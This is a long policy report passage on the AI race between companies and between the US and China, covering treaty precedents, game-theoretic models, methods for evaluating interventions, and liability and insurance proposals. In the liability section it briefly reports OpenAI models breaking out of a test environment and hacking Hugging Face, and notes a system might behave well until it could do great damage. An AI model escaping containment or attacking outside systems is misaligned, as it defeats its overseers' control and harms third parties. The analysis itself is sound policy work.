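A government that fears a rival state is reluctant to slow its own companies down, so it may refuse to pass the common rule that would correct the market. The dangers from companies and from states would be easier to manage if they were separate, because a government could then regulate its companies and negotiate with its rivals.

Chatham House finds that people who call for a slowdown are often told that the other side would win. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, seeks to protect the industry from strict regulation, and President Donald Trump has tried to stop individual US states from regulating AI. The European Union and Britain are unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, but they have also moved away from strict rules because they fear losing investment and offending Washington. Rivalry can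 therefore weaken regulation even in countries that aren't in the race.

Companies have good reason to encourage the fear of losing to a rival state. Rules cost them money, and a foreign threat is a strong argument against rules because the public can't check how close the rival is. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones couldn't, the race for AI would be effectively over. OpenAI was arguing about paying authors, not about safety. The claim may have been sincere, but OpenAI would have had a motive to make it even if it wasn't.

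Commercial competition can also intensify rivalry between states. Three American companies racing one another for customers may look to Beijing like a national effort to defeat China. Chinese officials might respond by pressing their own developers to hurry, and American companies could then cite that haste when arguing against regulation.

Rivalry doesn't weaken every kind of rule. A frightened government may control its companies very tightly, but it has more reason to make them secretive than to make them slow. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security. Since 2023, China has required developers to submit many public chatbots for security review, with particular attention to political content.

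### A separate cause or an obstacle to the cure?

State rivalry can raise the risk from AI by preventing governments from regulating developers. Similarly, a car parked across a fire station's doors can allow a fire to destroy a building. On Woodward's view of causation, the parked car is a cause of the destruction if moving it would have saved the building, even though the driver didn't light the fire. State rivalry is a cause in the same sense if, without it, governments would have regulated developers and the regulation would have reduced the risk.

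Rivalry between states can also make AI more dangerous without any involvement from companies. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a race in which only governments take part, by deploying weapons, and a government could run its own AI project even if it had closed every private developer. But private companies currently build most of the leading models and make most of the decisions about them, so the evidence that rivalry obstructs regulation is stronger than the evidence that it directly makes developers reckless. That could change quickly if armies took over the most advanced projects.

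Some of the opposition to regulation would exist even without competition from China. Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that Trump gave two reasons for rejecting a slowdown in September 2026. He said that the United States was well ahead of China and meant to stay there, and that warnings about AI were like warnings about global warming, which he calls a hoax. Someone who believes the second reason could reject a slowdown even if China were not competing.

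### A story that makes itself true

The main objection to this part of the competition account is that it helps create the race it describes. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it spreads distrust and makes it harder for countries to discuss safety. If the talk starts a real race, developers may neglect precautions, and any winner may hold far too much power.

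In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh found little evidence that the Chinese government had been racing the United States towards superintelligence. American companies and officials nevertheless said it was, and used the claim to justify moving faster and limiting chip exports. Such policies give China a reason to start racing. If it does, the claim becomes true and the people who made it appear to have been right all along.

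This has happened before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. But the United States had already begun to expand its own force, which gave the Soviet Union a real reason to do the same.

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Stafford and colleagues note that some worry remained until the first test in 1945, and that fear of a German bomb was part of the reason for going ahead. But the project continued even after the Allies had good evidence, by the end of 1944, that Germany had no bomb, and after Germany surrendered two months before the test. Rivalry hadn't disappeared, since the United States was still at war with Japan and some officials were already thinking about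 the Soviet Union. Still, the case suggests that a race can continue after the rival that prompted it has been defeated.

China may also want something different from AI. Its government's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, concentrates on spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services, and sets out no programme for building superintelligence. That year, Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that expected a decisive victory within a few years would probably have let them buy every chip they could get.

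There is also evidence on the other side. A government planning for a long race might refuse foreign chips to build up its own industry. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal. Chatham House says that China's investment in AI was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion, compared with $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States. The two figures may not cover the same things. China is plainly competing in AI, but it is much less clear that its government has been rushing to build superintelligence.

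Even if the objection is right and the race rests on a mistake, it is still dangerous, but correcting the mistake could end it, as with the false rumour about Birch. This matters for anyone who campaigns on the competition account, because telling officials that a race with China is under way, even as a warning, may persuade some of them to speed up AI development.

### What the two governments did

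Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House and *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the agreement in almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal.

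The day after the summit, Trump described the limits of the agreement to reporters: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." By early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), he had turned down joint work on safety and instead announced the voluntary accord with six American companies.

Trump's own treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then made the relationship sound closer. He said in November that the United States and China expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen a week later, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi said that AI should stay under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military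 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports just before the meeting, but BigGo is an aggregator and a weak source for this claim.

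These events show that the two governments can cooperate on AI to some extent, but so far they have done so only where neither had to slow down or give up any of the advantage they are competing for. A telephone line doesn't slow AI development, and a government can share ways of testing a model without promising to act on the results.

Xi's calls for cooperation are also hard to interpret. A country that is behind in AI gains if the leading country slows down, whether or not the one behind cares about safety. Goldstein suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. Xi could show otherwise by accepting inspections that applied to China too, but Chatham House thinks China can't accept any that would give outsiders access to its training methods or its models' weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model does).

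### The dispute over copying

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

The dispute adds to the distrust, but it also weakens a common argument for American haste. If Chinese developers keep up mainly by copying, an American pause would slow them too, because they would have nothing newer to copy. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Chinese progress comes from copying, but the larger the share, the less the United States would lose by pausing alone. It would still lose something, since Chinese developers could close the remaining gap and do their own research during the pause.

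### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

The stag hunt is a better model than the prisoner's dilemma for a loss of control that would kill people in both countries. Neither government would gain by being first to build a system that destroyed it, so each has a selfish reason to hold back if the other does. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their model when the temptation to take risks is moderate. Each state then holds back only if it expects the other to, so their expectations can make the same race much safer or much more dangerous.

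The prisoner's dilemma fits smaller dangers better. A state that gains better cyber weapons or a faster-growing economy can keep the benefit while other people suffer part of the harm from accidents. But one model may bring both smaller and larger dangers, and nobody can say in advance exactly where the larger ones begin.

Leaders' beliefs about the danger matter as much as the danger itself. A leader who thinks the warnings are a hoax puts the expected loss close to zero and will prefer to race whatever the rival does. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said after the September summit, which is how a player in a prisoner's dilemma would reason. With a president who thinks this way, evidence that the danger is real would probably achieve more than better inspections of China.

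### What earlier treaties show

People who think a race is inevitable often say that states never give up a powerful technology while a rival might keep it. Three treaties test that claim, but they are not a fair sample, because failed negotiations produce no treaty. In 1946, for instance, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working.

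The partial test ban of 1963 stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. The negotiators wanted to ban underground tests too, but these were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, the Soviet Union offered three, and they could not agree, so the treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from a distance. An explosion in the air releases radioactive dust that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, which was how the United States had learned of the first Soviet bomb in 1949.

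The treaty largely held, and it kept a great deal of radioactive fallout out of the air. It did little to slow the arms race, because all three countries went on testing underground and France and China refused to sign. Still, Washington and Moscow accepted this limit on testing less than two months after agreeing to set up a hotline, though they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous autumn.

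Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Substitutes turned out to be affordable, so the case fits the idea that rivals cooperate when it is cheap, but the treaty also changed the payoffs. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for the change. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, so governments knew which producers to watch. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

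The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of relying on a weapons ban without inspections. It banned an entire class of weapons, but a country that suspected cheating had to complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had unilaterally given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

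Compliance with the convention was hard to check because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, a dangerous quantity fits in a small building, and satellites can't see production. Governments later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and learn commercial and military secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, give much the same reasons for doubting that traditional arms control can work for AI. Its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would need to see a great deal that states want to hide in order to tell them apart.

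AI hardware looks more like the ozone case. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. Governments could count those chips and track where they go without seeing any model's weights. Checking what the chips are used for is much harder. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever secretly continues through a pause could take the lead. Better training methods also make smaller groups of chips more dangerous, so any limit on their number would have to tighten over time.

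States would also have no substitute for the AI they gave up, because nothing else offers the same prize. One answer is to reward restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side would lose something by breaking it. When the prize is large, however, it works only if the gap between the two sides falls within a limited range. It would also require the leader to open up while ahead, which Trump has refused to do.

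Vaynman and Volpe suggest a less ambitious arrangement, in which leading states and companies form a cartel and adopt standards that make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. The arrangement could reduce the fear and confusion that Jervis described, but it wouldn't limit how fast anyone built more capable civilian models.

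Even bitter rivals can therefore restrain themselves when they can detect each other's cheating or when cheating would gain them little. Cheating on the proposed superintelligence treaty might gain a state a lot, so the treaty would need a reliable way to detect it. Such a treaty may be unrealistic, but detecting a secret training run is partly an engineering problem, and the two governments could begin testing methods on their own data centres before either agreed to slow down.

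## How to check whether interventions follow from a diagnosis

Governments can sign treaties, but most organisations that worry about AI can only publish, campaign, sue, lobby or build tools. People who evaluate social programmes have spent decades assessing whether that kind of work fits the problem it is meant to address. They often have to do this without a controlled experiment, and sometimes before a programme has produced any results.

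### Links in a chain

In the 1990s, American foundations were paying for programmes to help poor neighbourhoods. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, Carol Weiss proposed evaluating them by writing down every assumption they relied on and checking which ones held, a method she called theory-based evaluation. Her example is a course that teaches disadvantaged teenagers a trade and good working habits. For it to succeed, they have to hear about it, sign up, keep attending and learn something. Then they have to look for work, find an employer who will take them, and keep the job. Weiss lists more than a dozen such steps. Several of them often fail, which helps explain why even the best courses raised employment by only 5% to 10%.

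The course also depends on the diagnosis that the teenagers are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. If the real cause is a shortage of jobs, the course can teach everything it promises without reducing unemployment, because a teenager who finds work will have taken a job that somebody else would have got. Weiss notes that the sponsors may have rejected this explanation, may think it matters less than their own, or may believe that somebody else is dealing with the shortage.

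Evaluators needn't check every link in a programme's theory and can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Someone studying a programme to help people quit smoking, for example, doesn't have to prove again that quitting is good for them. Weiss warned that a loosely worded theory is hard to test unless its supporters also spell out what they are not assuming. *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) examined six theory-based evaluations and found that they didn't always explain how the data bore on the theory. At least one did identify unnecessary parts of a programme.

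*Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative*, by Weitzman and Silver, reports a more serious doubt among researchers about whether the method can deal with rival explanations. For example, crime may fall after a neighbourhood programme because the economy has improved. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis partly to handle such cases. In ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a brief for an agricultural research initiative, he asks for a plausible theory of change, proof that the programme did what it planned, evidence that each link in the chain of expected results occurred, and an assessment of other possible causes. Evaluators use existing evidence to put together an account of the programme's contribution, then look for more evidence where the account is weakest and revise it.

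Mayne also separates what a programme controls from what it influences directly or indirectly. A think tank controls what it publishes. It has some influence on the officials it briefs, and much less on what a developer does a year later, which is usually what it cares about.

Evaluators have to judge a plan to prevent a global catastrophe without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. *Theory of Change Analysis* (Mayne, 2017) sets out criteria they can apply to a plan before it is carried out. Most work on AI risk needs this kind of check.

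A plan can also contradict its own diagnosis. *Inside or Outside the System?* (Posner and Vermeule, 2013) gives the example of a scholar who argues that all officials are hungry for power and that judges should therefore keep the others in check, even though judges are officials too. The paper calls this the inside/outside fallacy. Economists had met the same problem earlier, when they began to explain what governments do by the self-interest of officials and realised that such officials wouldn't take advice about the public good. The equivalent for AI would be to argue that competition gives developers no choice but to hurry, and then to ask them to slow down voluntarily.

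### Seven questions

The seven questions below are original to this report. They draw on work by Weiss, Mayne, and Posner and Vermeule, but no evaluator has tested them.

1. **Which cause does the organisation name?** The answer should come from what the organisation has published, and it should be definite enough to rule something out. "Bad incentives" might mean the prize or the externality, which call for different remedies. To name a cause is to say that the danger would shrink if the cause went away and all else stayed the same.

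2. **Which cause does each intervention act on?** An organisation may run a lawsuit, a school programme and a research team for three different reasons, so each needs its own answer. A lawsuit that makes a developer pay for harm to strangers acts on the externality. A deal to share the winnings acts on the prize.

3. **Would it change the choice of an actor who behaves as the organisation says actors behave?** In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, a fine of 3 points made care the better choice. A fine of half a point would have left both of them racing, and so would an open letter that changed neither their payoffs nor their beliefs.

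4. **Does it reach every competitor that matters, and how would the others react?** A competitor matters if it could take over the lead, so the list may include foreign developers and companies that don't exist yet. Suppose one of the three developers in Gan's model cuts its capability research from 50% of its computing power to 5%. The other two ease off only to 44%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. If the same limit bound all three, it would fall to 40%.

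5. **Does the diagnosis itself imply that someone will block it?** This concerns the people who would have to pass, pay for or enforce the intervention. If a government refuses to regulate AI because it fears a foreign rival, a bill to regulate AI has to overcome the same fear.

6. **Is it large enough and early enough?** Mayne advises evaluators to compare the size of a programme with the size of the problem before they do anything more elaborate. Timing can be just as unforgiving. Gan's scenario lasts 18 months and puts three-quarters of the danger in the last three. A law that took two years to pass would miss the whole period unless its supporters had started beforehand.

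7. **Could it make the race worse?** Warnings about a race can help to start one, and so can well-meant money. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers and finds that subsidising one that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety. Subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm, perhaps because it spends much of the money on speed and its rivals have to respond.

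An organisation can sometimes get past an obstacle that its own diagnosis implies, and Posner and Vermeule consider several ways to do so. The people who must act may have different motives from the people they are meant to restrain. Judges and voters, for example, don't sell AI. Motives may also change for a while after a shock, but anyone who relies on this has to explain why they would change and for how long. Posner and Vermeule think the soundest approach is to show people that they have misunderstood their own interests. For example, a campaigner could appeal to a minister's self-interest rather than public spirit by warning that the AI race could kill the minister too. This works only if the minister's private interest coincides with the public interest and the minister hasn't already noticed.

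### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts on each intervention. The examples assume an organisation that blames AI risk on a race between profit-seeking developers and between states.

| Verdict | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **It follows and could suffice** | It acts on the cause for every competitor that matters, in time and on a large enough scale, and there is a credible way past any block | A speed limit that all the leading states enforce and inspect |
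| **It follows but covers part of the cause** | It acts on the cause but leaves out some competitors or some of what makes haste pay | A law in one country that makes developers pay for harm |
| **It does not act on the cause but reduces harm** | The race goes on as before and does less damage | A stockpile of vaccines |
| **It conflicts with the diagnosis** | It can work only if the diagnosis is wrong, or it strengthens the cause | An appeal to each developer to slow down alone |

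The verdicts describe how well an intervention fits a diagnosis, and the diagnosis may be mistaken. An appeal to slow down could succeed if developers turned out to care about more than profit. Similarly, the essay *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* describes a hypothetical programme that gets good results through a mechanism its designers hadn't thought of. In such cases, the organisation should keep the programme and change its explanation of why it works.

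Some verdicts depend on whether the organisation thinks developers are in a stag hunt, where promises can work, or a prisoner's dilemma, where they can't. If it hasn't said which, it hasn't fully answered the first question.

Two interventions with the same verdict can also differ greatly in scale. A liability law for one American state and one for the whole European Union both cover part of the cause, so each verdict should come with a rough estimate of scale.

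### Seat belts and root causes

A remedy can help even if it leaves the root cause in place, though people who have found that cause are often tempted to dismiss such remedies. Seat belts save lives even though they do nothing about the reasons people drive too fast. Drivers who feel safer may take more risks (risk compensation), but this usually offsets only part of the benefit.

Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, argues that AI could be different because a developer can use an advance in safety research to build either a safer system that performs as well as before or a more powerful one that is as dangerous as before. A developer with a rival close behind may choose the more powerful system, and then the public gains nothing. But a developer that is already pushing performance as far as is practical can't turn the advance into more performance,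 so its system becomes safer. A small advance in safety research may therefore do more good among reckless developers than among moderately careful ones.

In Gan's model, improving safety research leads developers to race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If each month of safety research taught people twice as much, the risk would fall from 75% to 32% with developers working at their old speed. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 44%. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. A remedy that keeps two-thirds of its benefit is still a good one, so critics who object that the race would continue also need to show that it would cancel the rest.

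The opposite mistake is to assume that a remedy works because it acts on the right cause. The Biological Weapons Convention was a common rule, but without inspections it didn't stop the Soviet Union from developing biological weapons. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three developers to keep to the best common speed would also fail, since each would gain by speeding up again. Even a remedy that works may not go far enough. Halving how much a month's head start counts in the contest would cut the risk from 75% to 49%, which is a large improvement but still an appalling risk.

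A donor has to compare how much each intervention is expected to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 20%. A safety tool that is certain to cut it to 18% gives a reduction of 2 percentage points. A treaty that would cut it to 5%, but has only a 10% chance of success, gives an expected reduction of 1.5 points. The treaty acts on the root cause, but on these numbers the tool is the better use of the donor's money. If the treaty's chance of success rose to 20%, its expected reduction would be 3 points and the donor should switch to it.

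### "Others are doing the rest"

An organisation whose work addresses only part of the cause can often reasonably reply that it contributes to a larger effort. TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, written for evaluators in education, treats outcomes as the result of several factors combined. For example, an institute that designs inspections for data centres achieves little without a treaty, but governments may never sign a treaty if they have no way to check compliance.

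The reply is a claim about other people's work, so it needs evidence. In Weiss's hypothetical example, the sponsors of a training course believed the same about the shortage of jobs, and they could have been wrong. The organisation should be able to name the others and show that they have the money and staff to do their part in time. It helps if those others already use the organisation's work. The designer of inspections, for example, could point to negotiators who had asked for the designs. The organisation should also be able to say what would be missing if it closed, and what it would do differently if the others failed. Without such evidence, five groups could each publish research while assuming that one of the other four was persuading governments.

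An intervention that conflicts with the diagnosis isn't justified by being part of a larger effort. If developers respond only to profit, a hundred groups asking each developer to slow down unilaterally will achieve no more than one group would.

### The Hazel Institute

The imaginary Hazel Institute believes that developers skip precautions because they are caught in a race like the one between Alder and Birch. One precaution is a thorough three-month search for hidden faults before a model is released. Hazel writes free software that completes the search in one month.

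Hazel names the race as the cause, and its software affects one part of that race. Alder's temptation to race alone equals the advantage it gains by skipping the search, multiplied by the prize. The software reduces the advantage but leaves the prize at 8 points.

To see whether this would change Alder's choice, suppose that a three-month lead raised its chance of arriving first from 50% to 75%, and that a one-month lead raises it a third as much, to about 58%. If Birch is careful, Alder now does better by being careful too, with 6 points against 5.67 for racing. If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing, with 5 points against 4.33. The software has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Alder will now be careful if it thinks Birch is at least 67% likely to be, whereas before it would have raced even if it were certain that Birch would be careful.

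This depends on a short lead being worth less than a long one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a reckless developer always beats a careful one, however small its lead, but may suffer a setback and lose everything. Let p be the chance of that setback and s be how many times faster a reckless developer works than a careful one. When the final prize is far larger than any earnings along the way, the model reduces to two comparisons.

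Two careful developers share the prize. If both are reckless, they share it sooner, which makes it worth s times as much per month of work, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off being careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1. But in the model, care spreads only if it pays against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Against that rival, a careful developer gets half the prize or nothing, while a reckless one gets all of it or half. Before adjusting for speed and risk, the reckless developer gets three times as much on average, so care spreads only if s(1 − p) is less than a third.

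If Hazel's developers need 12 months without the search, they need 15 with the old version and 13 with the new one:

| Length of the search | Care is better for both if the chance of a setback is above | Care spreads if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Three months (s = 1.25)** | 20% | 73% |
| **One month (s = 1.08)** | 8% | 69% |

Here the software changes what developers do only if the chance of a setback is between 69% and 73%. Between 8% and 20%, it makes care the better outcome for both developers, but they still race. Overall, the software widens the range of risks over which developers race against their joint interest.

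Hazel's case therefore depends on how much difference one month makes. Judging by sales figures from OpenRouter, a month probably wouldn't decide today's commercial contest. If small leads began to widen instead of closing, the model of Han and colleagues would be the better guide.

Free software can reach every developer, including foreign ones, but Hazel can't make anyone use it. If Birch has been skipping the search altogether, it would still lose a month by using the free version. But nothing in Hazel's diagnosis suggests that anybody would block the software. Companies have no reason to lobby against it, which gives Hazel an advantage over a group that is trying to pass a law.

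Scale is a bigger problem. If being careful requires ten precautions, taken one after another and lasting three months each, Hazel has cut the total from 30 months to 28. To reduce the temptation to race by much, it would have to do the same for most of the other nine and keep all its software up to date as models became more capable.

The software could also speed up AI development. A developer that had always done the search can now release its model two months sooner and start on the next one, and its rivals may hurry in response. Among companies this would probably cancel only part of the benefit, but between hostile states it could raise the total risk, as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

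Hazel's software follows from its diagnosis but addresses only part of the cause. Hazel can fairly claim that the software makes it easier to be careful and might make cooperation possible, but not that it is ending the race, because the software doesn't change the reward for finishing first.

Hazel's best next step may be to make the search verifiable rather than faster. Alder needs to be 67% confident in Birch but has no way of knowing whether Birch has run the search. If the software produced a record that Alder could check and Birch couldn't forge, Hazel would be supplying the verification that a stag hunt lacks.

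## Testing the Center for Humane Technology

Before it turned to AI, the Center for Humane Technology campaigned against the way companies design social media. Tristan Harris, who had worked on design ethics at Google, co-founded it with Aza Raskin, and the two still present its podcast. They blamed social media's harms on its business model, arguing that a company that earns more the longer people stay online will design for whatever keeps them there, including outrage. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) argued that people had looked at what social media could do and ignored what its incentives made likely. He thinks they are repeating the mistake with AI.

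According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* (April 2026), states are competing for economic, military and political advantage and companies for market dominance, and both reason that "if we don't build it, someone else will". In *Areas of Work*, the Center's policy team grants that many people in the industry mean well, but thinks that competition erodes their caution and that little deters companies from rushing out risky products. The Center therefore identifies the rewards of winning, the harm borne by others and the rivalry between states.

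The Center for Humane Technology's *AI in Society* lists five problem areas. One is loss of control and another includes the use of AI to make weapons, but the other three are relationships, work, and people's shared sense of what is true. A measure that helps lonely teenagers has not failed if it does nothing about extinction. The test here is only whether the Center's work would also reduce catastrophic risk by acting on the causes the Center names.

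The Center hasn't settled whether the racers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Harris says that lawsuits, lost jobs and other risks are "nothing compared to the prize" of reaching AGI first, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, but the Roadmap says runaway AI is in no nation's interest, which fits a stag hunt better. Both could be right if the prisoner's dilemma applies to moderate dangers and the stag hunt to extreme ones.

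### From clarity to incentives

The Center sets out a two-step theory of change in *What We Do*. It first makes people see the incentives behind a technology ("creating clarity"), and then changes those incentives through legislation, lawsuits and public campaigns. Each step should help the other, since people who understand an incentive will support a law against it. The Center's podcast has had more than 27.5 million downloads, and *The AI Doc*, a documentary that features the Center's argument, reached American cinemas in March 2026.

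The Roadmap adds product design and social norms. Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at the Center for Humane Technology, explained the connection in its podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. If people come to think of AI as a product, they will expect its maker to take responsibility for it. That expectation builds support for a liability law, the law pushes companies towards safer designs, and safer designs change what people expect from the next product.

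One of the Center's slogans, that society doesn't need to slow innovation but only to raise its standards, fits badly with this. If safety work takes time, as the competition account holds, higher standards will slow developers down, and a law that didn't slow them would probably require very little. The slogan is more accurate for chatbots, where a company can stop a product flattering children without delaying anything important.

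### The seven principles

The causes in the table are those of catastrophic risk.

| Principle | Main measures | Cause it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Safe and transparent building** | Compulsory tests before release, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers | Harm borne by others |
| **2. A duty of care to the public** | Legal status as a product, liability for unsafe design | Harm borne by others |
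| **3. Design for human well-being** | Limits on human-like chatbots, protection for children, no legal personhood for AI | None, apart from the rule on personhood |
| **4. Meaningful work** | Taxes that favour employing people, apprenticeships, payments by AI companies towards the cost of lost jobs | The prize, slightly |
| **5. Rights and freedom** | Control over one's own data and likeness, limits on surveillance | None |
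| **6. International limits** | Cooperation between governments to calm the race and agree safeguards | State rivalry |
| **7. Balanced power** | More public say, independent technical advice for governments, wider sharing of the gains | The prize, if companies really had to share the gains |

Compulsory testing addresses harm to others because it makes a developer take some of the care it would take if it bore the whole loss itself. The rule on personhood belongs with liability. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, points out that if a chatbot were a legal person, victims might have to sue the chatbot, which has no money and no reason to change, instead of the company.

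The Center's measures on work could do more about the race than it claims. Furlong argues that only automation on a vast scale could repay the trillions of dollars investors have put into AI. If he is right, a tax on automation would shrink the prize for arriving first. In the prisoner's dilemma between Alder and Birch, arriving first is worth 10 points and arriving second 2. A tax that took half of each would cut the prize from 8 points to 4. If Birch was careful, Alder would then get 3 points whether it raced or was careful too. A higher tax would turn the game into a stag hunt. Nobody at the Center has proposed a tax of even half, and the version in its *AI Legislative Guide* consists mostly of tax breaks for companies that keep and train their workers.

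Such taxes might also help with the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which governments neglect citizens whose work they no longer depend on. A tax that keeps people employed prolongs that dependence. Apprenticeships help only if there are still jobs for the people who complete them.

### Making developers pay

Liability is the Center's most developed proposal. A company with a duty of care must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and must compensate the victims if it doesn't. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays when an unsafe design or an inadequate warning injures somebody. In *Policy in Action*, the Center asks legislators to state that AI is a product, so that its developers and victims know their legal position. Its legislative guide would extend the duty of care to "the public at large", which matters most for catastrophic risk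 because it covers people who never bought the product. Because several AI developers' chief executives have predicted a catastrophe, the companies would find it hard to argue that one was unforeseeable.

Suppose that, under such a law, Alder expects to pay damages if it races and nothing if it is careful. In the original game, Alder got 7 points for racing alone and 6 if both companies were careful, so expected damages of more than 1 point make care the better choice when Birch is careful. If Birch races, Alder gets 5 points for racing and 3 for care, so expected damages of more than 2 points make care better whatever Birch does. In the model, a shared catastrophe never makes care the better choice when Birch races, however bad it is, because Alder suffers it even when Birch is to blame. Damages fall on the company that raced, so strong enough liability works like the fine on racing developers,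 and neither company needs to trust the other to be careful.

The Center would also give limited protection from lawsuits to developers who meet certain standards for managing risk. This can strengthen the incentive to be careful, though it looks like a concession to the industry, because it widens the gap between what Alder would pay if it raced and what it would pay if it didn't. The effect depends on the standards. If they dealt only with how chatbots treat their users, a developer could meet them, keep its protection and race as before.

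Liability is a weaker deterrent against large disasters. Suppose haste adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost other people $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion. But a developer worth $500 billion can't pay more than it has, so it expects to pay at most $5 billion, a twentieth of the harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the disaster would have bankrupted the developer anyway, by wiping out its customers or the stock market, liability adds no deterrent because a court would have nothing left to take, and after an extinction there would be no court. Liability is therefore strongest for large but ordinary harms, such as an agent shutting down a hospital network, and weakens for the disasters that are the main worry in the competition account.

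Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, courts could add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened, while the company can still pay them. This works only if smaller accidents of the same kind happen before a disaster, which they wouldn't if a system behaved well until it could do great damage.

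A law that merely declared AI to be a product might also fail to cover accidents that happen inside a developer before anything goes on sale, which could include some of the most dangerous ones. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, the victim hadn't bought a faulty product from OpenAI, and one of the models that worried the company most had not been released. A general duty of care could cover an accident like that.

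### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against the damage they might cause. Suppose Alder must buy $20 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster at least that costly. The insurer would have to charge about $200 million a year, plus its own costs. If Alder convinced the insurer that it had halved the danger, it would save about $100 million a year. Alder would therefore pay for the risk every year, even if it never had to face the victims.

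The usual objection is moral hazard, meaning that insured people take less care because somebody else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, set conditions, make it pay part of any loss, and fund safety research. But they also have a record of underpricing policies to win business from one another, which would recreate the race in another form.

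Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate. One specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers against catastrophes, leaving everyday faults to the market, which already penalises them. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it covers. Each developer would then lose money when a rival had an accident, so it would have a reason to want its rivals inspected. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would then be inspecting itself.

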